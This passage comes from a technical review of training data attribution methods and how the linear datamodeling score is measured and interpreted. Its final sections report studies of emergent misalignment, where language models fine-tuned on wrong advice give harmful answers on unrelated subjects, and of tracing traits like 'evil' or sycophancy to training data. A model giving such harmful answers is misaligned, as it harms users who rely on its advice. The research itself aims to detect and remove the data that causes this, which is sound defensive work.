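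| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% |

Random halves still provide some useful evidence when there are two or three copies, but almost none when there are ten. The LDS can then even be higher for a method that ignores the copies. Suppose that the other 990 documents have effects of ±0.1 in equal numbers and that a method gets all of these right. If it gives each copy a score of 0, its correlation is close to 1. If it gives each copy a score of 1, which puts them at the top of the ranking, the correlation falls to about 0.71, because its predictions change with the number of copies in the subset while the copies' effect on the output almost always stays the same. Splitting the credit into 0.1 per copy gives a correlation of 0.995, but leaves the copies tied with 495 other documents.

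Deleting any one of the ten copies would not lower the output by 1, so someone who holds the retraining view could defend the LDS for penalising a score of 1. But a developer who wants the model to forget the fact must delete all ten, and so needs a method that ranks them all near the top.

A document's effect can also depend on which other documents the model trained on, as in the pyramid example. Suppose that documents 1 and 2 both place the largest pyramid in Giza, and that documents 3 and 4 both place Giza in Egypt. The model answers "Egypt" if it has trained on at least one document from each pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses a function with this structure to show what additive scores leave out.

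The paper scores each document by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output from adding the document to the training set, over all possible orders of adding the documents. The four documents are symmetric, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Any two values add up to 1/2, which predicts the same result for all six pairs, but four pairs succeed and two ({1, 2} and {3, 4}) fail. The LDS on these pairs is undefined because the predictions don't vary, even though the Shapley values are exactly right. A datamodel that predicts the output from the whole subset, without reducing it to four scores, can get a correlation of 1.

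A different function, in which every document adds 1/4 to the output, has the same four Shapley values. Choosing other scores would not improve the LDS. Each document appears in one of the two failing pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and in two of the four succeeding pairs. The average prediction is therefore the same for failing and succeeding pairs whatever the scores are, and any scores that vary give a correlation of zero.

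The same paper measured this loss on models trained from scratch. The models had to apply three relations in a row, each adding a fixed number to the previous result (with numbers wrapping round at 31). Each group of training examples taught one relation, and each relation had two interchangeable groups. The researchers trained a small transformer on each of many combinations of groups, fitted several kinds of datamodel to some of the results, and tested them on other combinations. For each datamodel, they compared the rank correlation from summing its Shapley values, as the LDS does, with the rank correlation from its direct predictions.

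| Datamodel | 8 groups, summed scores | 8 groups, direct prediction | 12 groups, summed scores | 12 groups, direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Tensor train | 0.358 | 0.697 | 0.031 | 0.164 |

The kernel datamodel predicts from similarity to combinations it was fitted on, and the tensor train is one of the paper's own nonlinear models. With eight groups, reducing either model to one score per group cuts its correlation roughly in half, leaving it little better than the linear model's. With 12 groups, even direct prediction is poor. These figures don't indicate how much an LDS loses on ordinary data, because the task was built to contain strong interactions and the results come from one random seed for the transformer with eight groups and two with 12.

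Two other experiments in the paper better show how large the problem usually is. One fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-7B on 88 combinations of documents linking sports with kinds of music. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in unseen results, compared with 67% for a tensor-network model and 73% for an ensemble of tensor-network models. The other experiment trained models on arithmetic expressions of different lengths. For the longest expressions, interactions accounted for as much as 66% of the variance partway through training but about 22% at the end. An additive model that left 22% of the variance unexplained could still have a correlation of 0.88.

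Saunshi and colleagues suggest why sums often work fairly well. If models trained on overlapping random subsets usually give similar outputs, complicated interactions can't account for much of the output. They measured this similarity for 1,000 test examples on a scale with a maximum of 1, and about 44% scored above 0.9. But their measure includes the average level of the output as well as its variation between subsets. A test example therefore scores highly if the models are confident on it whichever subset they were trained on, even if interactions cause most of the small variation between them. The LDS measures only this variation.

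### What random halves leave out

A developer who deletes documents will usually delete a few chosen ones and train on everything else. A random half of the training set almost never resembles that dataset, because a half that leaves out a given document also leaves out about half of the others, including documents that might have taken its place.

A third version of the relation task, with 24 groups, shows how much this can matter. Three interchangeable groups taught each relation that the datamodels had to account for, and the datamodels were fitted to 1,024 random combinations of groups. On new random combinations, a model that allows interactions between up to three groups left 34% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for the linear model. The researchers then used both models to predict the effect of removing all three groups behind one relation while keeping the other 21.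 The interaction model did worse on this test, with a typical error of 3.9 in the log-probability of the answer, compared with 2.7 for the linear model. The test required extrapolation, because the combinations used for fitting contained 12 groups on average and hardly ever as many as 21. The tensor train did best on both tests, so the two results can agree, but predicting random combinations better doesn't guarantee predicting these removals better.

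For this reason, some researchers also test small removals. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) mainly uses the LDS but adds a brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples one must delete before a prediction flips. This count depends only on the documents that a method ranks highest. However, deleting documents in order of their individual scores can miss groups of interchangeable ones.

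The LDS also doesn't directly measure how well scores predict the effect of adding new data, such as a correction or a hundred counterexamples, because all of its subsets come from the existing training set. If effects were purely additive, the scores would extend easily to new data, since a second copy of a document would have as much effect as the first. But in the ten-copy case, an eleventh copy would have no effect.

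Averaging over queries also hides how much the score varies between them. An average LDS of 0.4 could mean 0.4 on every query, or 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. *Daunce* averages over 10,000 test images, and Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models partly because the average stabilizes quickly when there are enough queries. But with 100 subsets, the correlation for a single query has a standard error of about 0.1, which is large when typical scores are 0.2 to 0.4.

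The queries people investigate are also unlikely to be typical. Saunshi and colleagues found that linear datamodels fit well where a classifier was confidently right or confidently wrong, and poorly near the boundary between two answers. An output that surprised a developer might be near that boundary, in which case additive scores will probably be less accurate for it than the average LDS suggests.

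### Changing the subsets, the units or the datamodel

Researchers can use subsets smaller than half the data. A random tenth would omit all ten copies of a fact about 35% of the time, so 100 subsets would be enough to show the effect. But models trained on these subsets would learn much less, and a document might influence them only because so little else was available.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove a random 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

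This test is closer to what a developer does when deleting a small part of a dataset. Removing 1% of the data produces only about 1/25 of the variance that removing half does, so ordinary noise between runs could easily hide the effect unless the runs are tightly controlled. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting point and the order of the data so that only the deletion differs, because they want to study one particular model rather than the average result of a training procedure.

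Removing 1% of the documents at random still doesn't solve the problem of interchangeable documents, because the chance of removing all ten copies is about one in 10²⁰. It also doesn't make the LDS more sensitive to the top of the ranking, because the sampling fraction cancels out when effects are additive. In the 1,000-document example, the method that misses the five important documents would still get 0.82.

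Scoring groups instead of single documents can help with copies. If an investigator treats the ten documents as one unit, a random half of the units will omit all ten half of the time, which makes their combined effect easy to measure. But the investigator has to know in advance which documents belong together. Software can find exact duplicates, but ten articles that state the same fact in different words are harder to group, and searching by shared words or meaning might be the best way to find them. Grouping also doesn't solve the pyramid problem, because the two kinds of document depend on each other but aren't interchangeable.

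Nonlinear datamodels drop the assumption of additive effects altogether. A table of the output for every possible subset of d units would have 2ᵈ entries, which is far too many to measure. Tensor-network datamodels approximate it with a small number of products. One version has the form

prediction = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼ zⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if unit j is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, r runs over the products, and the coefficients a and b come from fitting the model to retrained results. A single product can represent an interaction between all d units. The ten-copy fact needs only two products, since the output is 1 minus the product of the ten terms (1 − zⱼ). That takes 40 coefficients, compared with 1,024 entries in the full table.

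On the 24-group task, the tensor train left 7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 26% for a kernel datamodel and 67% for a linear one. But even a compact formula has to be fitted to informative subsets. In that task, one random combination in eight omitted all three groups behind a given relation, so the datamodels had plenty of examples to learn from. If every retrained model was trained on at least one of the ten copies of a fact, a nonlinear datamodel has no evidence of what would happen without any of them.

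These models are also far from ranking the documents in a large training set. The retraining experiments used between eight and 24 groups. A larger test, with 500 units, involved choosing examples for a model's prompt, which requires no retraining. A developer can currently use a nonlinear datamodel to learn which sources of data work together, but not to decide which of a million documents to read.

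Better prediction doesn't always lead to a better choice of data, even here. The researchers used each datamodel to pick the best set of three groups out of the 24 for each of ten sequences of relations. When the number of observed combinations rose from 512 to 1,024, the tensor train's unexplained variance fell from 19% to 7%, but its picks covered every required relation for only eight sequences, down from ten. The three-way interaction model, which left 34% unexplained, produced correct picks for all ten. These results come from a single random seed, so a difference of two sequences may be chance. Still, picking the best set depends on the few predictions at the top of the list, and a measure of average error over random combinations gives them very little weight.

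## How noise, averaging and settings change a reported score

Two papers report very different linear datamodeling scores (LDS) for EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Quirke and colleagues give 0.257 on 50 queries, while Vary and colleagues give 0.464 on 481 queries for a version that averages the scores from ten models. Because the queries also differ, averaging may not account for the whole gap. Whether EK-FAC counts as a high-LDS method therefore depends partly on how researchers ran the test.

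### Noise between training runs

Researchers can average only a few training runs on each subset, so the outputs they record are noisy. For one query, let σ_F² be the variance of the true average output from subset to subset (the signal), and σ_ε² the variance between runs on the same subset (the noise). Averaging R runs leaves noise with a variance of σ_ε²/R. This noise is unrelated to the method's predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But it does increase the variance of the outputs, which is in the denominator of the Pearson correlation:

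measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models by training each one 20 or 40 times on every subset. The table applies their median λ values to a method with a true correlation of 0.5.

| Model and data | Median λ | Reading with 1 run per subset | With 5 runs | With 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (a small image classifier) on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
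| BERT (an older language model) on QNLI, a question-answering task | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The image classifier is probably noisier than the two language models because each of its runs starts from new random parameters, while theirs start from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would have a measured correlation of only 0.77 with five runs per subset, and 0.48 with one.

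For a given query, the factor is the same for every method tested on the same retrained models, so noise doesn't favour one method over another. Comparing scores between papers is less safe. Suppose one paper reports 0.35 for method A on CIFAR-10 with five runs per subset, and another reports 0.30 for method B with one run. If λ is 3.43 for every query, the true correlations are 0.45 for A and 0.63 for B.

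Noise matters more when researchers remove less data. On CIFAR-10, removing 1% of the training data instead of half would weaken the signal and raise λ to about 87. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would then have a measured correlation of 0.23.

Leave-one-out effects are extremely noisy. Two independent measurements of the same quantity have a correlation of 1/(1 + λ), so the 0.04 that K and Søgaard found implies a λ of about 24. Even a method that predicted the average effects perfectly would correlate at only 0.2 with one set of measurements, and raising this to 0.9 would take about 100 repetitions of every deletion. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, saying that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy" and that a low correlation with it doesn't prove an attribution method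 wrong.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it. They train at least two models per subset, compute the variance between runs on each subset, and average these variances over the subsets. Before computing the correlation, they divide that average by the number of runs per subset and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. For example, if the signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 3.43 and there are two runs per subset, the averaged outputs have a variance of 2.715. A true correlation of 0.5 is then measured as 0.30. Subtracting 1.715, half the noise variance, restores the correlation to 0.5.

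Without the correction, researchers with a fixed number of training runs must choose between more runs per subset and more subsets. Even with the best split, halving the error bound that Vary and colleagues prove takes eight times as many training runs, compared with four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs without correction.

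With two runs per subset, researchers can also use the formula to calculate what the usual five-run LDS would have been and compare it with published figures. Vary and colleagues do this to match the five-run procedure with fewer retrainings.

### Too few subsets

Using few subsets also lowers the LDS on average. The reason involves a second rank correlation, Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the bridge example, the predictions and outputs put 13 of the 15 pairs of subsets in the same order and two in opposite orders, so Kendall's coefficient is 11/15, or 0.73, while the Spearman correlation is 0.886.

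When researchers draw M subsets at random, the Spearman correlation they should expect is a weighted average of the two true coefficients:

expected reading = [ (M − 2) · Spearman + 3 · Kendall ] / (M + 1)

Kendall's coefficient is usually closer to zero, so it lowers the expected score. If predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the true Spearman correlation is 0.48 and Kendall's coefficient is 0.33. The expected score is then about 0.39 with four subsets and 0.478 with 100. At the usual 100 subsets, this bias hardly matters, and noise between runs is a much bigger problem.

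The bias matters more to researchers who want to use fewer subsets. Averaging over 2,000 queries removes most of the random error, but every query has a bias in the same direction. Solving the formula for the true Spearman correlation gives an unbiased estimate:

corrected reading = [ (M + 1) · measured Spearman − 3 · measured Kendall ] / (M − 2)

In a test with TRAK on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. But this accuracy applies to the average over queries. For a single query, most of the error with so few subsets is random, and the correction doesn't remove random error.

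### Averaging scores over several models

Attribution scores are noisy too. They depend on which trained model supplied the gradients, and often on a random projection or random sampling inside the method. Averaging the scores from E models reduces this noise, and the LDS rises approximately as

LDS with E models ≈ limit / √(1 + c/E)

where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the method's predictions, and the limit is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. (Strictly, the formula applies to Pearson correlations.) If c were 3 and the limit 0.5, one model would give 0.25 and ten would give 0.44. The method would be the same in both cases, but only the second score would look high.

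Training ten models takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make several variants of each trained model by randomly switching off a tenth of the units in some layers (dropout). In three tests on image classifiers, TRAK got a higher LDS from five trained models with dropout than from 25 without it. On a model that generates music, one trained model with dropout did better than ten without. They also tried training small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) for the music model. One base model with three adapters matched five separately trained models and took 78% less training time. Each experiment used only 5,000 training examples.

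Averaging over training runs cannot explain all of the gain, because all the dropout variants of one model share the same run. *Daunce* also works from a single model. It continues training copies of that model on slightly altered objectives, then scores each training example by how closely its loss and the query's loss vary together across the copies. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was similar to EK-FAC's, and in some cases higher.

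### Explaining one deployed model

Variation between training runs is noise only if the question is about the average run. A developer with one deployed model may need to know how the documents interacted with the initial weights and data order of the run that produced it.

Suppose that one in ten training runs with a certain document produces a model that reveals a password, and that no run without the document does. The document then raises the probability of a leak by only 0.1. If a developer averages attribution scores over the deployed model and nine others, the document will probably get a low score, because it made no difference in most of those runs. But if the deployed model leaks the password, the developer needs to find that document.

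Averaging over random projections or internal sampling is still worthwhile for this developer, because the noise they add is an error whatever the question, and reducing it requires no more training. Averaging over other trained models may remove part of what the developer wants to know. Deng and colleagues measure the benefit of ensembles by LDS, which is higher when predictions hold across many retrained models, so their results don't show how much a user with one model would gain. A better test would keep the starting point and data order fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do for MAGIC.

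Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and each attribution score as a random variable. They found that variation between runs was often larger than the influence of a single training example. Pairs of a training example and a query with a consistent influence were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs. This is sensible advice for making general claims about a dataset, but in the password example it would lead the developer to distrust a correct result.

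Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They measure this by the change in the mean, which they note is what the LDS tests, and also by the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In a toy regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They propose versions of the LDS that use these other measures. In their first experiments, which are small, the rankings of training examples differ between measures.

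There is also a theoretical reason to use influence functions on a single model. If training runs for long enough and settles in a local minimum, and some further assumptions hold, differentiating through every step of that run gives nearly the same answer as an influence function computed at the end. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9. However, MAGIC's large lead over existing methods on CIFAR-10 suggests that ordinary training runs may be too far from these conditions for the result to help much.

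### The function whose gradients a method uses

Researchers running an LDS experiment choose which output to record from the retrained models and which function the attribution method differentiates. In theory the two should match. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that a mismatch can give a much higher LDS.

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise. In training, it receives an image with random noise ε added and predicts that noise as ε_θ. Its loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖². Zheng and colleagues recorded this loss from the retrained models, so the natural choice for TRAK was to differentiate the same loss. They also tried differentiating the average of ‖ε_θ‖², the squared size of the prediction, which does not measure whether the prediction is right. On generated images from a model trained on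 two classes of CIFAR-10, switching to the squared size raised the LDS from 0.155 to 0.239.

Zheng and colleagues then tried functions between and beyond these two by changing the relative weights of the predicted and the true noise. LDS was lowest with equal weights, which give the real training loss, and putting more weight on either one raised it. They suggest that the alternative functions preserve more information about how the prediction depends on the parameters, but say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

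The modified method (D-TRAK) had a higher LDS than TRAK and also picked better images to delete, even though theory favoured TRAK. For each method, the researchers deleted the 1,000 training images it ranked highest for a generated image, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. The median similarity between the old and new images, where 1 means identical, was 0.881 for D-TRAK and 0.943 for TRAK, so deleting D-TRAK's choices changed the images more.

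*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) analyses why TRAK suits diffusion models poorly, derives a replacement from the models' properties, and reports a higher LDS than existing methods on several image datasets. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) attributes images without using the model. It compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, using weights from a formula for the ideal noise-removing function, and reports an LDS close to that of gradient methods.

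If a method that doesn't use the model can nearly match gradient methods, then much of a high LDS on these datasets probably comes from relationships between the images themselves, which any similar model would learn. Knowing those relationships would be useful to an artist who has no access to the model, but less useful to a developer who wants to know what is specific to one model.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

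The safest comparison uses one set of retrained models for both methods, so that the subsets, training runs, queries and recorded output are all the same. The methods' own settings can affect the score as much as the choice of method.

| Setting | Examples | Effect on the LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per subset | 3 (Zheng and colleagues), 5 (Park and colleagues) | Fewer runs lower it |
| Number of subsets | 50 (Deng and colleagues), 300 to 400 (Vary and colleagues) | Fewer subsets lower it slightly |
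| Models averaged for the scores | 1 to 100 | More models usually raise it |
| Noise levels sampled per image, for diffusion models | 10 or 100 | TRAK rises from 0.058 to 0.159 |
| Training set | Two or ten classes of CIFAR-10 | TRAK falls from 0.159 to 0.103 with ten |

The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who also found that TRAK's best LDS did not come from the final checkpoint. Searching for the best checkpoint amounts to tuning the method on the test, so a fair comparison would include the same tuning for the other method.

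Readers can adjust for some of these differences. If a paper reports λ, they can convert its score to a different number of runs per subset. Vary and colleagues forecast the LDS of large ensembles to within 0.008 using two to five members, so readers can compare scores at equal ensemble sizes without training all the models. No formula converts a score from one dataset, model or set of queries to another. Published error bars don't help much either. Zheng and colleagues compute theirs by resampling the subsets, which shows the random error but not the bias from using only three runs per subset.

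Whether researchers record the probability of an answer or its log-odds can also affect the score if they average several runs per subset, because the two averages can rank the subsets differently. With one run per subset, the choice makes no difference because both measures give the same order. But suppose two runs on one subset both give a probability of 0.6, and two runs on another give 0.999 and 0.1. The first subset then has the higher average probability (0.60 against 0.55) but the lower average log-odds (0.4 against 2.4).

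## Removing documents to change a model's behaviour

Deleting documents and retraining is the practical task closest to what the linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures, so methods with a high LDS should be more likely to be useful for this task than for any other. The best evidence comes from small classifiers, because researchers have measured both the LDS and the effect of removal on the same kinds of model. For language models, they have mostly tested removal alone, so any link to the LDS depends on LDS results from other settings.

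### Flipping a classifier's predictions

Ilyas and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 predictions by deleting training images that their datamodels ranked highly. Their output f was the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the strongest rival, so a negative margin means a mistake. A datamodel predicts the new margin by subtracting the scores of the deleted images from the current one. An investigator can go down the ranking until the scores add up to more than the margin, delete those images, and retrain to check whether the prediction flips. If the margin is 3 and the top images each score about 0.02, this takes roughly 150 deletions. A smaller set might also work, so the test gives only an upper limit on the fewest deletions needed to flip the prediction.

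Park and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK. Scores computed from 100 models were about as effective as datamodels fitted on 50,000 models. At the speeds they report, the TRAK scores would take about 100 minutes on one graphics processor and the datamodels about 17 days. TRAK's LDS on the same kind of classifier reached 0.355 with 100 models, so here a method with a high LDS was also good at identifying examples to remove.

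The two sets of scores were less alike than this result suggests. Among training images that the datamodel gave any weight, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the datamodel's averaged only 0.26. The two methods may agree about the top few images and differ on lower-ranked ones. Or many different sets of images may be able to flip the same prediction, in which case this test can't distinguish one good method from another.

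Bae and colleagues ran both tests on four classification datasets: FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and RotatedMNIST (rotated handwritten digits). After each deletion, they retrained the model with three random seeds. Deleting the examples selected by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than deleting those selected by representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK or EK-FAC influence functions.

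The RotatedMNIST result is the most informative. The researchers trained the model on four of the five angles, then on the fifth, and deleted images from the first stage only. TRAK and influence functions can't separate the two stages. In settings like this one, SOURCE computed from a single model usually had a higher LDS than the other methods averaged over ten models. Its lead in the removal test was also larger than on the ordinary datasets. SOURCE was therefore the best method on both tests, and its advantage was biggest in the same kind of setting.

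LDS and the removal results agreed less well on CIFAR-10. It was the only dataset where SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when every method averaged its scores over ten models. SOURCE still did best at removal there. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because SOURCE had the highest LDS on CIFAR-10 when each method used a single model.

Deleting from the top of a ranking instead of at random probably explains more of such differences than using halves does. Bae and colleagues found that methods usually kept the same order when the subsets left out more or less of the data. The exception was leaving out a single example, where every method's correlation dropped sharply. Park and colleagues found that when TRAK predicted random halves well on a test image, it mostly predicted random three-quarters well on that image too.

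The CLIP experiment by Park and colleagues is a harder test, but they did not measure the LDS on CLIP. They trained the model on captioned photographs from MS COCO. For each of 100 image-caption pairs and each of three methods, they deleted 400 examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and trained ten models from scratch. This took 3,000 runs for one deletion size.

Deleting the documents TracIn selected had no significant effect. Deleting those selected by TRAK lowered normalised similarity by 0.36, and deleting nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11. The researchers normalised each similarity by dividing it by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all pairs, so 0.36 is about a third of the distance between a badly matched pair and a well matched one. A deletion that shrank every similarity by the same proportion would leave the normalised scores unchanged.

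LDS results from other models correctly predicted that TRAK would do best in this test. TRAK had scored 0.188 on ImageNet, a large image collection, where TracIn scored 0.008, and 0.416 on the question-answering task QNLI, where TracIn scored 0.077. The LDS didn't predict how the other methods would rank. Representation similarity also had a low LDS on classifiers, yet deleting nearest neighbours had nearly a third of TRAK's effect on CLIP. A low LDS on one kind of model is therefore not enough to rule out a simple similarity search on another.

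### The cost of nearly exact scores

The methods in these experiments make rough estimates, whereas MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, predicts the results of small random deletions almost perfectly. A developer might therefore expect MAGIC to be the best tool for choosing which documents to delete.

The first obstacle is the amount of computation each query needs. MAGIC works backwards through the training run from a single query output. Each pass covers all the training examples but only one query, so 100 queries need 100 passes. EK-FAC estimates the curvature once and reuses it, so each further query adds only one gradient and a comparison with the training gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues left both MAGIC and SOURCE out of their evaluation because they scale poorly to many queries.

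A developer who wants to change a general behaviour can avoid much of this computation by averaging the behaviour over all the test prompts, which leaves one number to differentiate. Averaging doesn't help someone who wants a separate list of documents for each of 100 facts.

The second obstacle is that Ilyas and Engstrom deleted examples at random. Some random deletions raise the output and others lower it, so they largely cancel. Deletions from the top of a ranking all push the output the same way, so the total change can be much larger. MAGIC's scores are derivatives, which describe the effect of a small change in the examples' weights exactly, but using them to predict the effect of a large change requires extrapolation. An LDS near 1 is encouraging, but random deletions don't test this extrapolation.

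### Choosing a set of documents

The k documents with the largest individual effects may not be the best k to delete, even if each document's own effect is known exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that leave-one-out effects tend not to capture the combined effect of a group of documents, citing work by Hu and colleagues (2024) and Patel and colleagues (2026).

In this invented example, five documents support a model's false claim about who designed a bridge, and the strength of the claim is 15.

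- A1 and A2 each supply half of an inference. Deleting either one lowers the strength by 4, and deleting the other as well makes no further difference.
- Deleting B lowers it by 3, whatever else is missing.
- C1 and C2 state the claim in different words. Deleting one of them lowers the strength by only 0.5, but deleting both lowers it by 8.

A developer who can delete only two documents might choose them in any of three ways.

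| Rule for choosing | Pair deleted | Fall in strength |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest leave-one-out effects | A1 and A2 | 4 |
| The largest effect, then the largest after measuring again without that document | A1 and B | 7 |
| The two largest average effects over random halves | C1 and C2 | 8 |

The first rule wastes a deletion, because A2 does nothing once A1 is gone. Measuring again after each deletion fixes this, but it doesn't find the C documents, because each looks unimportant while the other is there. It also takes a lot of compute. Deleting 400 documents in ten rounds of 40 would take ten rounds of scoring, with retraining in between.

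The third rule finds the best pair. Suppose each document is present in half of the training sets, independently of the others. C1 then adds 0.5 when C2 is present and 7.5 when C2 is absent, for an average of 4. B always adds 3. A1 adds 4 when A2 is present and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. A datamodel fitted to random halves would learn these averages, so using it to choose documents would work better than using perfect leave-one-out effects.

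This favours the retraining view, at least for small groups. Park and colleagues train TRAK's models on random subsets partly so that the scores handle duplicated examples better. MAGIC's nearly exact derivative doesn't have this advantage. Like a leave-one-out effect, it describes how much a document matters when almost all the others are still in the training set, so MAGIC would probably give C1 and C2 low scores.

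For larger groups, such as ten documents that state the same fact, averages over random halves fail too. Trying every possible set is also infeasible, because there are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 50 documents from 5,900.

### Filtering out emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on, for example, bad advice about one subject gives harmful answers on many. This is hard to fix by removing documents because thousands of training examples can teach the same bad behaviour. Jaburi and colleagues wrote a 2025 paper on filtering such data, which they withdrew from a conference, according to the reference list of *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026). Four of them worked on a later study with much more retraining.

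In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had another model score ten answers to each. To build the query, they weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, and the query captured misalignment rather than advice-giving in general.

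The researchers used several methods to choose a fifth of the training examples to remove. For each method, they retrained the model 12 times, once for every combination of four random starting points and three data orders. One baseline was WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful prompts and answers.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
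| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential according to EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential according to EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

EK-FAC clearly found examples that mattered more than others, and its ranking was also informative in the middle. Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on one group at a time. The groups ranked as more influential generally produced more misalignment. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top group than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom group.

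Even with a good ranking, removing the top fifth of the examples left a model that misbehaved in 40% of its answers. Deletion on this scale couldn't solve the problem because the dataset was redundant. A random 5% of the examples, or 295 of them, produced as much misalignment as the full dataset, and removing a fifth leaves 4,720, which is 16 times as many.

A developer with this dataset would do better to remove all the bad advice, and a classifier may be the best tool for that. Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC). Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing those WildGuard selected. EK-FAC is therefore more useful to someone who can delete only a limited number of examples and wants the largest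 effect.

Cosine similarity between gradients at the final checkpoint ignores curvature and runs much faster than EK-FAC, but it was only slightly worse at choosing what to filter. In the LDS tests by Bae and colleagues, EK-FAC influence functions generally did better than TracIn, which also ignores curvature, on models trained close to convergence. TracIn had the higher LDS on models trained for only three epochs. Paulo and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so an LDS from a similar setting may have predicted their small gap.

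They used gradient similarity to repeat the filtering test on ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every case, removing the most influential fifth led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. For most models, the difference was larger than with WildGuard's scores.

The responsible examples also differed between models. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, while for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. These differences between models support the main argument for attribution methods that use the model itself.

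The qualities a reader can see in the examples explain only part of their influence. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by EK-FAC.

### Searching for a trait instead of an answer

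A single bad answer can be a poor query because much of its text is unrelated to the bad behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked about revenge, recommended buying a weapon but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions matched this answer with groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

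Their alternative begins with a trait. For a trait such as "evil", researchers can find a direction v among the activations of one layer, so that activations further along v go with more of the trait. Concept Influence then replaces the gradient of the answer in the influence function with the gradient of the trait:

∇(v · a(query))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(query) stands for the activations on the query. Kowal and colleagues also derive two much cheaper scores by dropping the curvature and most of the gradient calculation:

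Projection Difference = v · [ a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) ]

Vector Filter = v · a(training answer)

Projection Difference compares the answer in the training data with the answer the model would already give to the same prompt. A high score means the example pushes the model towards the trait. Vector Filter leaves out this comparison, so it can give a high score to an example that only repeats what the model already does.

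On 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful. The harmful halves contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They deleted different shares of the data from the top or bottom of each ranking, retrained the models, and had a judge score them for evil or sycophancy.

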